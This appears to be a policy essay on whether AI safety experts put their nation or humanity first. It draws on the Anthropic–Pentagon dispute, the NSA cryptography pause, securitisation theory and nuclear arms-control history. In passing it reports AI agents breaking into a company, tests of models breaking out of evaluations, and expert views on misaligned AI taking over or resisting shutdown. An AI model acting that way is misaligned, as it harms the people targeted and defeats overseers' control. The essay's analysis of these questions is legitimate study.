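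An expert with national-security values might agree with Hegseth that an elected government should decide how the country fights, or with Amodei that unreliable weapons would endanger American soldiers. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* describes a court brief in which members of the scientific community also appealed to the national interest. The brief called Anthropic's technical concerns legitimate and said the designation would harm American competitiveness.

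Amodei justified the limit on weapons mainly by saying that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". Better technology and proper oversight could therefore remove the objection. The limit would protect foreigners for now, since American weapons are mostly aimed at them, but the concern Amodei stated was for "America's warfighters and civilians".

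### Whom the surveillance limit protects

The other limit rested more on values. Amodei wrote that mass domestic surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values", and would presumably object even if the technology worked perfectly. DW reported that the Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal. Amodei answered that some of it is legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

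The two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance", a term that Lawfare notes has no fixed meaning in American law. Filming everyone who walks up to the Pentagon's door is legal, but intercepting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants is not.

Under any of these meanings, the limit protects only Americans. The same statement supports "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, and later added a similar promise. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that this promise covers "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

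A critic writing for Tech Policy Press asked about non-Americans. The US Constitution protects Americans' domestic communications from government snooping, but other American rules authorise the government to intercept those of foreigners abroad. A promise to stay within the law therefore gives a Kenyan very little protection. Amodei argues that the law has not caught up with what AI can do to Americans. If he is right, it has not caught up with what AI can do to foreigners either, and it protected them less to begin with.

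Anthropic could defend the distinction between domestic and foreign surveillance without saying that Americans matter more. A government can arrest and prosecute its own citizens, and one that watched all of them could crush the opposition and stay in power. The loss of American democracy might then harm people everywhere. This is a good reason to treat domestic surveillance as especially dangerous, but it doesn't show that mass surveillance of foreigners is acceptable. The United States can also do things to foreigners that it may not do to its citizens, such as kill them in drone strikes.

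A limit on AI surveillance could protect foreigners without ending espionage. It could let the Pentagon use AI to spy on Chinese generals but not to profile millions of ordinary people abroad. Many experts with national-security values would reject even this limit, because they would not want to give up information that might prevent an attack.

Americans also have a selfish reason to want a wider limit. Just Security warns that the government could cite a supposed foreign connection to use the Pentagon's surveillance powers on people inside the United States. The administration had already designated foreign groups as terrorist organisations, which made it easier to investigate Americans with even remote ties to them.

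The limit's wording fits national loyalty better than either of the broader loyalties Amodei has expressed. It leaves out Canadians and Germans as well as Chinese people, so it doesn't protect the citizens of democracies as a group. But Anthropic was bargaining with a customer that wanted no limits, and it may have asked only for what it thought it could get. Anthropic's behaviour in a negotiation with an allied government would be better evidence. If Anthropic insisted on protecting that country's citizens but not Americans, the principle would be that no government should spy on its own people.

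### Safety language and military standards

Other critics think AI safety experts have made military use of AI more dangerous. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means replacing established safety engineering methods with vaguer ones that use the same words. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

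Chauncey Starr was an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped develop risk analysis for nuclear power. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. He recommended, for example, that nuclear power cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers can design a reactor to meet a limit like that and then test whether it does.

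Nobody has set such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have instead decided for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and have justified this with talk of extinction and a race with China. They cite the 2025 op-ed by Amodei and Pottinger as an example of the arms-race argument.

They also describe how the meaning of "safety case" has changed. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The strictest standard allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies have used the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability. An officer who sees the familiar term may think that a model has been tested to the engineering standard when it hasn't.

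Khlaaf and Myers West argue that, as a result, armies adopt general-purpose models too early. Attackers can tamper with commercial models' training data, and small errors can add up to a strike on the wrong target. Khlaaf and Myers West point to the Israeli army's use of such models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, despite evidence that the models perform poorly in Arabic. They conclude that rushing to beat China could leave the American military weaker than China's. That risk gives an expert with purely national values a reason to insist on slower, stricter testing.

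Their evidence that the language of AI safety caused this is weaker. The Pentagon had plenty of other reasons to want AI quickly, and in January 2026 it openly dismissed such language. The "Responsible AI" section of Hegseth's AI strategy was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In the dispute that followed, Anthropic used an argument about reliability to refuse a military use, which is the opposite of what Khlaaf and Myers West feared.

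Tests of a model's general abilities can also show whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break out of a test. Traditional safety cases were not designed to assess this. A targeting system's failure rate, for example, gives no information about whether the model inside it could do either. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, which counts against Khlaaf and Myers West's view that fears about autonomous AI are speculative.

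Their point about who decides is much harder to answer. Anthropic said in its statement that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but it didn't give a failure rate that would be acceptable. It was content for the Pentagon to use the same technology for operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic chose this limit itself, though the limit may be sensible. Hegseth's demand for "all lawful uses" was no better, because the government can have the right to choose a weapon without knowing how often it fails.

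People with either loyalty could want Congress to set those limits, but they would still have to agree on whose deaths to count. A limit on accidental deaths among American troops would protect the people who operate a weapon, while a cosmopolitan would also want it to cover civilians near the target.

### Dangerous discoveries

AI companies can now find weaknesses in the cryptography that protects messages, payments and state secrets. People in every country depend on much of the same cryptography, so a weakness in it endangers all of them until they replace it. Whoever learns of the weakness first can also use it to spy on the rest.

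In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the American government about weaknesses that their models had found. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

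An American cosmopolitan might also have reported first to Washington, even though doing so looks like national loyalty. Publishing a weakness before anyone can fix it would help criminals everywhere, and few organisations other than governments can organise a repair on that scale. The two loyalties differ more over what should happen next. The NSA protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it has reason to fix a weakness at home but leave it open abroad. An expert who counts everyone equally would want foreign hospitals and banks to get the fix too.

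Officials can warn everyone without revealing the weakness. That week, American officials urged organisations to move faster to newer encryption, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Users in any country can follow this advice, which also protects Americans whose data passes through foreign companies.

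*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Chinese researchers or criminals find the same weakness, an American pause will only have delayed the repair.

The strength of this argument depends on how quickly others make the same discovery. Suppose someone else has a 5% chance of finding a weakness each month. The chance that it stays secret for a year is then 0.95^12, or about 54%. At 10% a month, it is about 28%. The monthly chance could rise quickly as Chinese models catch up with American ones.

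If others are likely to find the same weakness soon, an expert with purely national values should agree with Goldwasser, because keeping it secret would give the country little offensive advantage and leave its own systems exposed. The NSA's request could still make sense for a short time if a small team is less likely to leak details before engineers have a fix. A long pause would be harder to defend for anyone who worries about falling behind China, because Chinese researchers could continue.

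Experts with the two loyalties would disagree if a weakness were likely to stay secret for ten years. An expert with national-security values might let the NSA quietly repair American systems and keep reading other countries' messages. An expert with cosmopolitan values would object that this left people abroad exposed for a decade to a danger that Americans knew how to remove.

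## What happened when earlier dangers were treated as national

Once a government treats a discovery as a matter of national security, as the NSA did with the new weaknesses in cryptography, it can more easily justify secrecy and let fewer people take part in the decision. Nathan Sears, whose security policy for humanity Hobson and Corry criticised, used a theory of how issues come to be treated as security matters to explain why great powers so often fail to remove dangers to humanity. If Sears was right, experts who describe AI as a national danger make a shared remedy less likely, even if they privately care about everyone.

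### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in a 1998 book. They kept the traditional idea that security is about survival. But as E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* explains, they treated security threats as social constructs, which people create by agreeing to regard something as a threat. This happens in four steps:

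1. Someone with authority, such as a president or a general, declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", usually a state.
2. The speaker says that only extraordinary measures can save it.
3. An audience whose consent matters, such as a legislature or the public, accepts the claim.
4. The government takes measures that the audience would normally have refused, such as mass surveillance, detention without trial or war.

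An attempt can fail at the third step. When the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk to national security, one court accepted the claim and another rejected it.

Whether people see a danger as a security matter depends on more than the number of deaths. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman (2024) imagines a country that builds a coal power station near its border, and the smoke kills ten of the neighbour's citizens a year. Almost everyone would think the neighbour insane to bomb the power station. If the same country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a real option.

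Buzan and Wæver's later idea of macrosecuritisation covers claims to defend the West, socialism or Islam as well as humanity. During the Cold War each superpower claimed to defend something larger than itself, but this did not make their rivalry any less dangerous. An expert who wants to protect "the free world" is therefore making a macrosecuritising argument that is still directed against an enemy.

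Experts can also make their case without describing AI as a matter of survival. Governments regulate aircraft and medicines through ordinary politics, with standards, tests and arguments about cost. Much of the work on AI safety, including Amodei's proposed law on outside testing, would fit this model.

### Sears's theory of failure

*Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post, reprints the abstract of the doctoral dissertation Sears finished shortly before his death in March 2023. No world government can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the great powers decide together whether to act. Sears described two competing ways for their leaders to see the danger, as a threat to humanity that calls for mutual restraint or as a rival's threat to the nation that calls for strength. He argued that states fail to act when the national view prevails and leaders fear "the Other" more than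 the danger itself.

Sears proposed three conditions that influence which account wins:

- how stable the distribution of power among states is;
- how powerful the domestic groups promoting each account are, and what they want;
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threat.

He studied three cases in detail: international control of atomic energy (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI from 2014. According to Futerman, he also looked more briefly at nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss.

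Sears counted a case as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to authority described an existential threat to humanity and proposed extraordinary measures against it, but states did not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralise the danger. This definition leaves a lot of room for judgement about what counts as enough.

| Danger | What states agreed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Nothing | An arms race |
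| Nuclear proliferation, 1968 | Most states promised not to build the bomb | The existing arsenals, and a few new ones |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | A ban on possessing them | No inspections, and a large secret Soviet programme |
| Ozone, 1987 | Limits on harmful chemicals, and later a phase-out | A slowly healing ozone layer |

Futerman counts the last three as at least partial successes, along with nuclear winter. Uchaev and Kvartalnov are stricter, concluding in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. They find the existing explanations for these failures ad hoc and look for a better one in how people think about time, since an audience must believe that humanity's time may run out to accept a warning of extinction.

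The biological weapons case can be classified as a success or a failure, depending on whether one looks at the treaty or the danger. Two rivals renounced a whole class of weapons in the treaty, but the Soviet Union kept making them in secret, in larger quantities than before.

### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

Gideon Futerman, who writes on existential risk, applied Sears's theory to "Situational Awareness" in July 2024. He counted 31 mentions of national security in Aschenbrenner's text and six of humanity. The text used "existential" seven times, but only one use clearly referred to AI's threat to humanity, while three described a race with China. Futerman concluded that Aschenbrenner had presented China as the threat and America as what needed protection.

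Word counts are poor evidence of what Aschenbrenner values, since a writer who hopes to persuade Washington has reason to mention national security often. But Futerman's argument does not depend on Aschenbrenner's values. Futerman accepts that Aschenbrenner is not a pure nationalist and probably thinks an American victory would protect the whole world. He argues that national framing has the same effects whatever the writer's motives, because officials who accept it will seek supremacy and stop considering restraint. If he is right, someone who wants an American lead for humanity's sake does as much damage as a nationalist by using the same framing.

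Futerman also doubts that America would use a lead for safety. To build the lead through a government project, Aschenbrenner's supporters would have to convince officials that national survival depended on speed, and then convince the same officials that it no longer did before the lead could be used for safety. Futerman cites two cases in which officials kept racing without a close rival. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, continued after the German bomb project had failed. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles, though the United States was ahead.

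Futerman thinks the danger of war would rise too, because a nuclear-armed rival might attack before a superintelligence was ready if it expected the system to defeat its deterrent. He adds that states that understood the problem might prefer to forgo superintelligence together and keep the present balance of power, even if they did not fear losing control of AI.

### Replies to Futerman

Stephen Clare replied that Futerman had treated the decision as a choice between stories when it depended on incentives. Aschenbrenner had argued that a treaty would be unstable because a country that broke it might gain a permanent advantage. If so, describing AI as a danger to humanity would not remove the reason to cheat. Futerman admitted missing this passage, but answered that a ban might be stable among states mainly concerned with their own safety, and that predicting a race can help cause one. Clare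 agreed that Aschenbrenner was too dismissive of cooperation. He still wanted evidence that national framing was more dangerous on balance than pursuing cooperation, which has its own risks, such as lasting authoritarian rule.

Incentives alone could also explain Sears's pattern. Rival governments have good reasons to distrust each other, and they will probably talk about national security as well. The talk would then accompany the failure without causing it. The political scientist Florian Rabitz explains failures to regulate new technologies without referring to framing. When a technology is new, nobody knows what it will do and some states are much better at it than others, so they cannot agree on strong rules. By the time the uncertainty fades, societies have come to depend on the technology.

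Sears has too little evidence to decide between these explanations. His ten cases involve only about six separate dangers, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. AI is one of the three he studied in detail, and its outcome is still unknown. A better test would compare governments that faced similar incentives but described the danger differently, but few such pairs exist.

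Another objection concerned Sears's definition of macrosecuritisation failure. Futerman had written that national framing is "definitionally" dangerous if it leads to such failure. A reader answered that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Failure, as Sears defines it, already includes leaving the danger in place, so it is trivially true that failure is dangerous. Evidence is needed to show that national framing causes failure. Futerman conceded that the sentence was poorly written and the definition slippery, because states might deal with a danger effectively without treating it as an emergency for humanity.

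Several readers also doubted that AI could be framed as a danger to all humanity. One had moved towards Aschenbrenner's view because national-security officials seemed the only people likely to influence a Republican administration. Futerman was also pessimistic about that administration, but thought ordinary regulation would still be safer than a national project. Events in 2026 partly support each side. The Trump administration has shown little interest in dangers to humanity, as the critics expected, but it agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents while both governments were competing hard.

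Futerman's values led him to some unusual advice. Most experts of either loyalty want AI companies to protect their models from foreign spies. Futerman was unsure, because poor security makes racing less attractive. A company gains little from a costly advance if a rival can steal it. He even thought America might do good by giving its models to China. Someone with national-security values could accept the argument about racing as a reason for caution, but would be unlikely to support giving the models away.

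### The 1946 plan for international control

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb to help the Allies win the war later wanted no country to have one. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory at Los Alamos, did the most to shape the technical side of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which an American government committee published in March 1946. The report questioned whether inspectors could catch every country that diverted uranium from power stations to bombs, and proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, leaving only harmless work to individual countries. Any national uranium mine would then break the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for.

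Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch had added a demand that no country be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) opens with this quotation.

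The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first and agree on controls later. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while America was still armed, whereas Gromyko's would have required America to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. At the end of December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

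All three of Sears's conditions were unfavourable: the distribution of power was changing fast, powerful Americans wanted to keep the monopoly, and the leaders were not convinced. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) develops Sears's argument about the bomb. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of that paper, says that Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

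But incentives could also explain the same facts. A Soviet leader who cared about humanity might also have refused to depend on America's promise to disarm later. And if Stalin never considered the idea, better wording from Washington would probably have made little difference.

The scientists' mixed loyalties did not prevent them from agreeing. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had served one country in wartime and still wrote a detailed plan that would have ended its nuclear monopoly. But they had no Soviet counterpart, because Soviet physicists were working on the bomb in secret under Stalin's police chief and could not have joined an open campaign for international control. Chinese AI scientists are much freer to meet foreign colleagues, as the International Dialogues show, though they too work under a government that punishes dissent.

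Futerman expects negotiations on superintelligence to be easier than those of 1946 in one respect, because nobody would have to give up an existing weapon. This is true of superintelligence itself, but a simple freeze would preserve America's advantage in computing power, and Chinese officials might dislike it for the same reason Gromyko disliked Baruch's plan.

International agreement on AI is also harder to reach because experts still disagree about whether people would lose control of superintelligence, whereas everyone knew in 1946 that the bomb worked. Yet Stalin rejected international control of atomic energy even after Hiroshima. That is a reason to doubt that a serious AI accident would bring governments together, as some experts expect.

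### Why the bomb stayed

Leaders rejected control of nuclear weapons while the danger was still uncertain, and by the time the danger was clear, their armies and alliances depended on the weapons. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* calls this an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology becomes harder to control as people come to understand it.

The same summary gives a second reason, the timing of the risk. Nuclear deterrence probably makes major wars rarer, but if it ever fails, the war will be much worse. If the chance of failure were 1% a year, the total risk would be about 8% over a president's eight years in office and about 63% over a century. Each leader gets most of the benefit of peace and passes most of the risk on to later generations and other countries. So even an expert with purely national values could object to deterrence if they counted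 their country's future citizens as well as its present ones.

This may or may not apply to AI. If developers could make superintelligence safe once and for all, the danger would pass, whereas the danger of nuclear war returns every year. But *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* suggests that the work of making AI safe may never be finished. It uses an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. A company that cares mainly about the near future will always be tempted to climb one more rung.

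### Arms control as a national idea

Countries still cooperated on nuclear weapons after the failure of 1946. Adler found that a network of American experts produced the ideas behind the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, one of the main nuclear agreements of the Cold War. Most belonged to the national-security establishment. Some were physicists who had worked in wartime weapons laboratories, and others were economists and mathematicians at RAND, which then did research mainly for the US Air Force.

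Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser, came to support arms control through his work as staff director of the Gaither Study of 1957, which examined ways to protect the American population from a nuclear attack. In a later account quoted by Adler, he said the work convinced him that no defence effort, however large, could prevent enormous loss of life, and that "both the Russians and ourselves would suffer terribly". Wiesner could want an agreement with Moscow without changing his loyalty, because he had changed his mind about what would keep Americans alive.

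The experts' most surprising idea was that defence could be dangerous. If each side has 1,000 missiles and one side builds a system that can shoot down 100, the system is almost useless against a full attack, because 900 missiles get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the enemy's missiles, the system can stop all 100 that remain. Both sides would therefore be safer without such systems, because each would see the other's as preparation for a first strike and would build more missiles or consider striking first itself.

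According to Adler, most American military leaders found such theories odd because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces. The arms controllers also had rivals among the experts. One school of strategists wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, while peace campaigners wanted to abolish nuclear weapons or create a world government.

Their ideas reached the Soviet Union partly through meetings between scientists, such as the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, and partly through official talks. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the argument about defences when the American defence secretary put it to him in 1967. Five years later his government signed a treaty that limited each country to two defended sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each.

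Adler attributes the change to the spread of the experts' ideas, but the Soviet government had other reasons to sign. American missile defences were technically better, and a race to build them would have been expensive. The Soviet government could therefore have accepted a limit on American defences without believing the experts' theory. The theory probably still mattered, because without it neither side would have had an obvious reason to give up a means of protecting its own people.

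This case is awkward for Sears's theory because experts who thought about the nation's survival, and spoke mostly to their own government, helped produce an agreement between enemies. The theory can still account for it, because the treaty did not remove the danger, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. Cooperation that only stabilizes a danger is a smaller achievement than ending it, but it may be the most that experts with national loyalties can usually deliver.

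AI experts might be able to take the same route by persuading each government that certain systems endanger their owner. If an American general and a Chinese general both believed that an AI improving itself without supervision threatened the army using it, each could support a limit out of national loyalty. But arms controllers were trying to preserve an existing balance, in which minor cheating changed little. No such balance exists in AI, where many experts believe a small lead could become decisive.

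The Soviet experts also had years to study the American theory and make it their own. Experts who expect superintelligence within a few years cannot count on having that long.

### Teller and the test ban

From the mid-1950s, American scientists argued in public about a ban on nuclear tests. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists from many countries. Edward Teller, a physicist who had done much to create the hydrogen bomb, thought the danger from fallout was small and America needed tests to develop better weapons. He also believed the Soviet Union would cheat on a ban.

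Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that summer to decide whether instruments could detect secret tests. According to a historian of the talks whom Adler quotes, Western delegates often expected to convince the Eastern ones "by logical argument". The two sides agreed that a network of 160 to 170 land stations could detect all but the smallest explosions. Within months, new American data showed that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought.

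Opponents of the ban then found a larger problem. Albert Latter, a RAND physicist, calculated that setting off a bomb inside a huge underground cavity might reduce the shaking of the ground by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, checked the theory and accepted it. In 1959 he explained his opponents' best technical argument to the Soviet delegates in Geneva, although it embarrassed him to suggest that their government might cheat on such a scale. The two camps still shared a standard of evidence, but they went on disagreeing about whether the Soviet Union would dig such a cavity.

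In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could easily detect them, but left underground tests legal. Teller testified against even this treaty, but the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The partial ban ended most of the fallout, but both superpowers kept developing weapons and carried out hundreds more tests underground.

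The dispute over verification helped keep underground tests out of the treaty, as one would expect from Haas's view of divided experts. But the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which frightened both governments and improved relations between them, probably did more than any scientific argument to bring them to an agreement.

Disagreement over facts explains the split better than differences in principled beliefs such as loyalty. Teller had grown up in Hungary and feared Soviet power. Bethe had left Nazi Germany and worked on American weapons for years. Both wanted to protect the United States, but they took opposite sides because they disagreed about the value of further tests and the likelihood of cheating. Bethe was on the same side as Pauling, whose reasons had much more to do with people everywhere.

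Adler cites a historian's judgment that atomic scientists, once they had influence, proved "remarkably like the politicians". Futerman more harshly accuses Teller of helping officials accept untrue claims about Soviet abilities during the missile defence debate of the 1980s. Bethe's conduct in Geneva suggests that a community can survive deep disagreement over policy as long as its members test each other's claims honestly. Shared loyalty will not make up for the loss of that honesty if some members stop.

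AI negotiators could copy the compromise of 1963 by banning only what they can verify, such as very large training runs, but the activities they left out might be more dangerous. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, which did the public less harm because they released little fallout. An AI agreement that still allowed research might leave open the most dangerous route, which is why MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research as well. Seismologists could also compare their instruments' readings with real explosions, while nobody has an equally reliable way to detect a new algorithm.

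### The ozone agreement

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required large cuts in CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. Almost every country has since joined the protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over the coming decades.

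Futerman treats the case as evidence that a humanity-wide framing can win. The danger was shared, since CFCs from any country thinned the ozone over all of them. But the United States also had strong national reasons to act. Ultraviolet light causes skin cancer, and American officials estimated that the country would gain far more than it spent even if no other country cut CFCs. Large American chemical companies could also hope to sell the substitutes. An expert could therefore support the agreement out of purely national values or out of equal concern for everyone.

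The case seems to fit Lewis-Jones's argument better than Sears's. Lewis-Jones also wants security policy to protect humanity, but he argues that this will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security. In Montreal, most states could see it that way. He is less hopeful about nuclear weapons, because the states that have them depend on them for their sense of identity. Someone who thinks of America as the world's leader in technology might find it hard to give up a lead in AI for a similar reason, even if the lead made Americans less safe.

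Armies did not need CFCs to defeat their enemies, which may explain why rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union did not stop the Montreal Protocol. AI's military value is the main reason not to expect it to follow the same course. Companies also had substitutes for most uses of CFCs within a few years. No safe substitute for superintelligence would give its owner the same power, although existing AI could supply many of the benefits people want.

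The protocol's rules on trade and aid would also suit an AI treaty. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, while poorer members got more time and money to make the change. MIRI's draft does something similar with access to AI chips. But a country that left an AI agreement might hope to gain a decisive military advantage, whereas leaving the ozone agreement would have gained it little more than cheap refrigerants.

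## What the evidence shows about a split among the experts

It is hard to tell whether different loyalties divide AI safety experts, because they are still trying to persuade governments and choose many of their public words with an audience in mind. By contrast, historians can check what the nuclear scientists said in public against letters and memoirs that came out decades later.

### Wording that changes with the audience

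In 2023 few politicians knew much about AI, so advocates of AI safety could decide how to introduce it. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, recalls that advocates talked about national security to convince conservatives and about restraining big technology companies to convince liberals. What they said in these conversations is therefore poor evidence of what they cared about.

By early 2025 this approach had stopped working, partly because many politicians had come to see AI safety as Biden-era regulation. Some advocates proposed calling it "AI security" instead. Leicht thought that if a head of AI security warned Congress about loss of control, politicians would soon recognise last year's head of AI safety. In Leicht's view, a new name would help only after a change of agenda, but there was little discussion of which old policies the advocates would drop. Adding "hawkish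 export controls" to their agenda had not been enough.

The evidence on export controls is hard to interpret because experts may back them for different reasons. Some support them because they want America ahead or fear a close race, but others may have added them to their proposals to get a hearing.

People who borrow wording as a tactic may also come to believe it after defending it for years. One of Leicht's readers quoted a history of the campaign for a nuclear test ban, in which scientists who started from moral concerns found that they had to uphold the nuclear deterrent to influence policy.

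Governments changed their wording too. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and added a team on criminal misuse. But *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) notes that the original institute already aimed to tackle chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. The institute gave up some work on social harms, but a researcher there studying biological weapons could have continued the same project under the new name.

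According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, the US government had renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by June 2025, and the international network of such institutes had also dropped "safety" from its name by December. The new names were unlikely to change regulation much, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025).

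The distinction between safety and security barely exists in China. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* points out that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. In February 2025, Chinese researchers launched a body whose English name is the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. A translator could have written "Security" instead of "Safety", and a reader who sorted experts by vocabulary would then have put the same researchers in the other group.

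### Three tests of conviction

Since wording is unreliable, it helps to ask three things about an expert:

1. Does the wording change with the audience? An expert who warns generals about China and students about humanity is probably fitting the message to the listener in at least one case.
2. Has the expert accepted a cost for the position, such as a lost contract or job?
3. Does the recommendation change when the facts do?

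None of the tests is decisive alone. An expert's message may be consistent only because an employer approved it. Experts who make a sacrifice for their stated views show that they mean them, but the sacrifice identifies their loyalty only if the other loyalty would not have led them to make it. Anthropic presumably lost revenue when it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, but both an American nationalist and someone who wanted democracies to lead for humanity's sake would have made that choice.

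Dario Amodei has said he would accept a verified global pause. That is an answer to the third test, but a patriot could accept such a pause too, because it would leave America ahead. A more revealing question would be whether he would accept an agreement that made everyone safer but let China catch up.

### What surveys and interviews have asked

No published survey appears to measure directly whether AI safety policy experts put their own country before humanity. Existing surveys mostly measure beliefs about facts.

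Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, about a tenth of those emailed the survey. Their answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, while others expected advanced AI to behave like an agent with drives of its own. Of those who knew little about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 41% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea well.

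The experts are split over causal beliefs. An expert who thinks people can always switch AI off has much less reason to fear an AI race, whether they are loyal to humanity or to their nation. Field suggests that some of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with the dangers, but we can't conclude this from the survey, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about them.

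The survey also gives little information about AI safety experts, who made up 9.3% of respondents. Field's averages for this group are all consistent with exactly seven people, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, the safety experts' average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. Seven people with similar training could easily agree about the danger and still disagree about China, which Field did not ask about.

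Field also gave each participant one of four short texts and then asked some of the questions again. One text was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", and another was a magazine article that did not mention human-level AI or extinction. None of the four changed people's views by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. One participant did express national feeling in a written answer Field published, complaining that America is restricting AI while "enemy nations" overtake it.

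Interviews can reveal reasons that a questionnaire misses. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, asking how human-level AI might arrive, how it might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one and what mistakes the field had made. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it.

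Some experts criticized the field for encouraging a race by supporting the leading AI companies, while others criticized it for calling for a pause. So experts disagreed over slowing down before the disputes of 2025 and 2026. But McLean's list of questions did not mention countries, and nobody from MIRI, which later drafted the treaty with China, was available for an interview.

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, is a newer survey that covers treaties and China. It reports 362 responses that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. More than 80% of respondents expected countries' rules on AI to be closer to fragmented than coherent in 2035. More than 70% thought a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make the rules more coherent. Asked what might lead to a binding agreement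 among many countries, respondents most often chose a deal between the United States and China.

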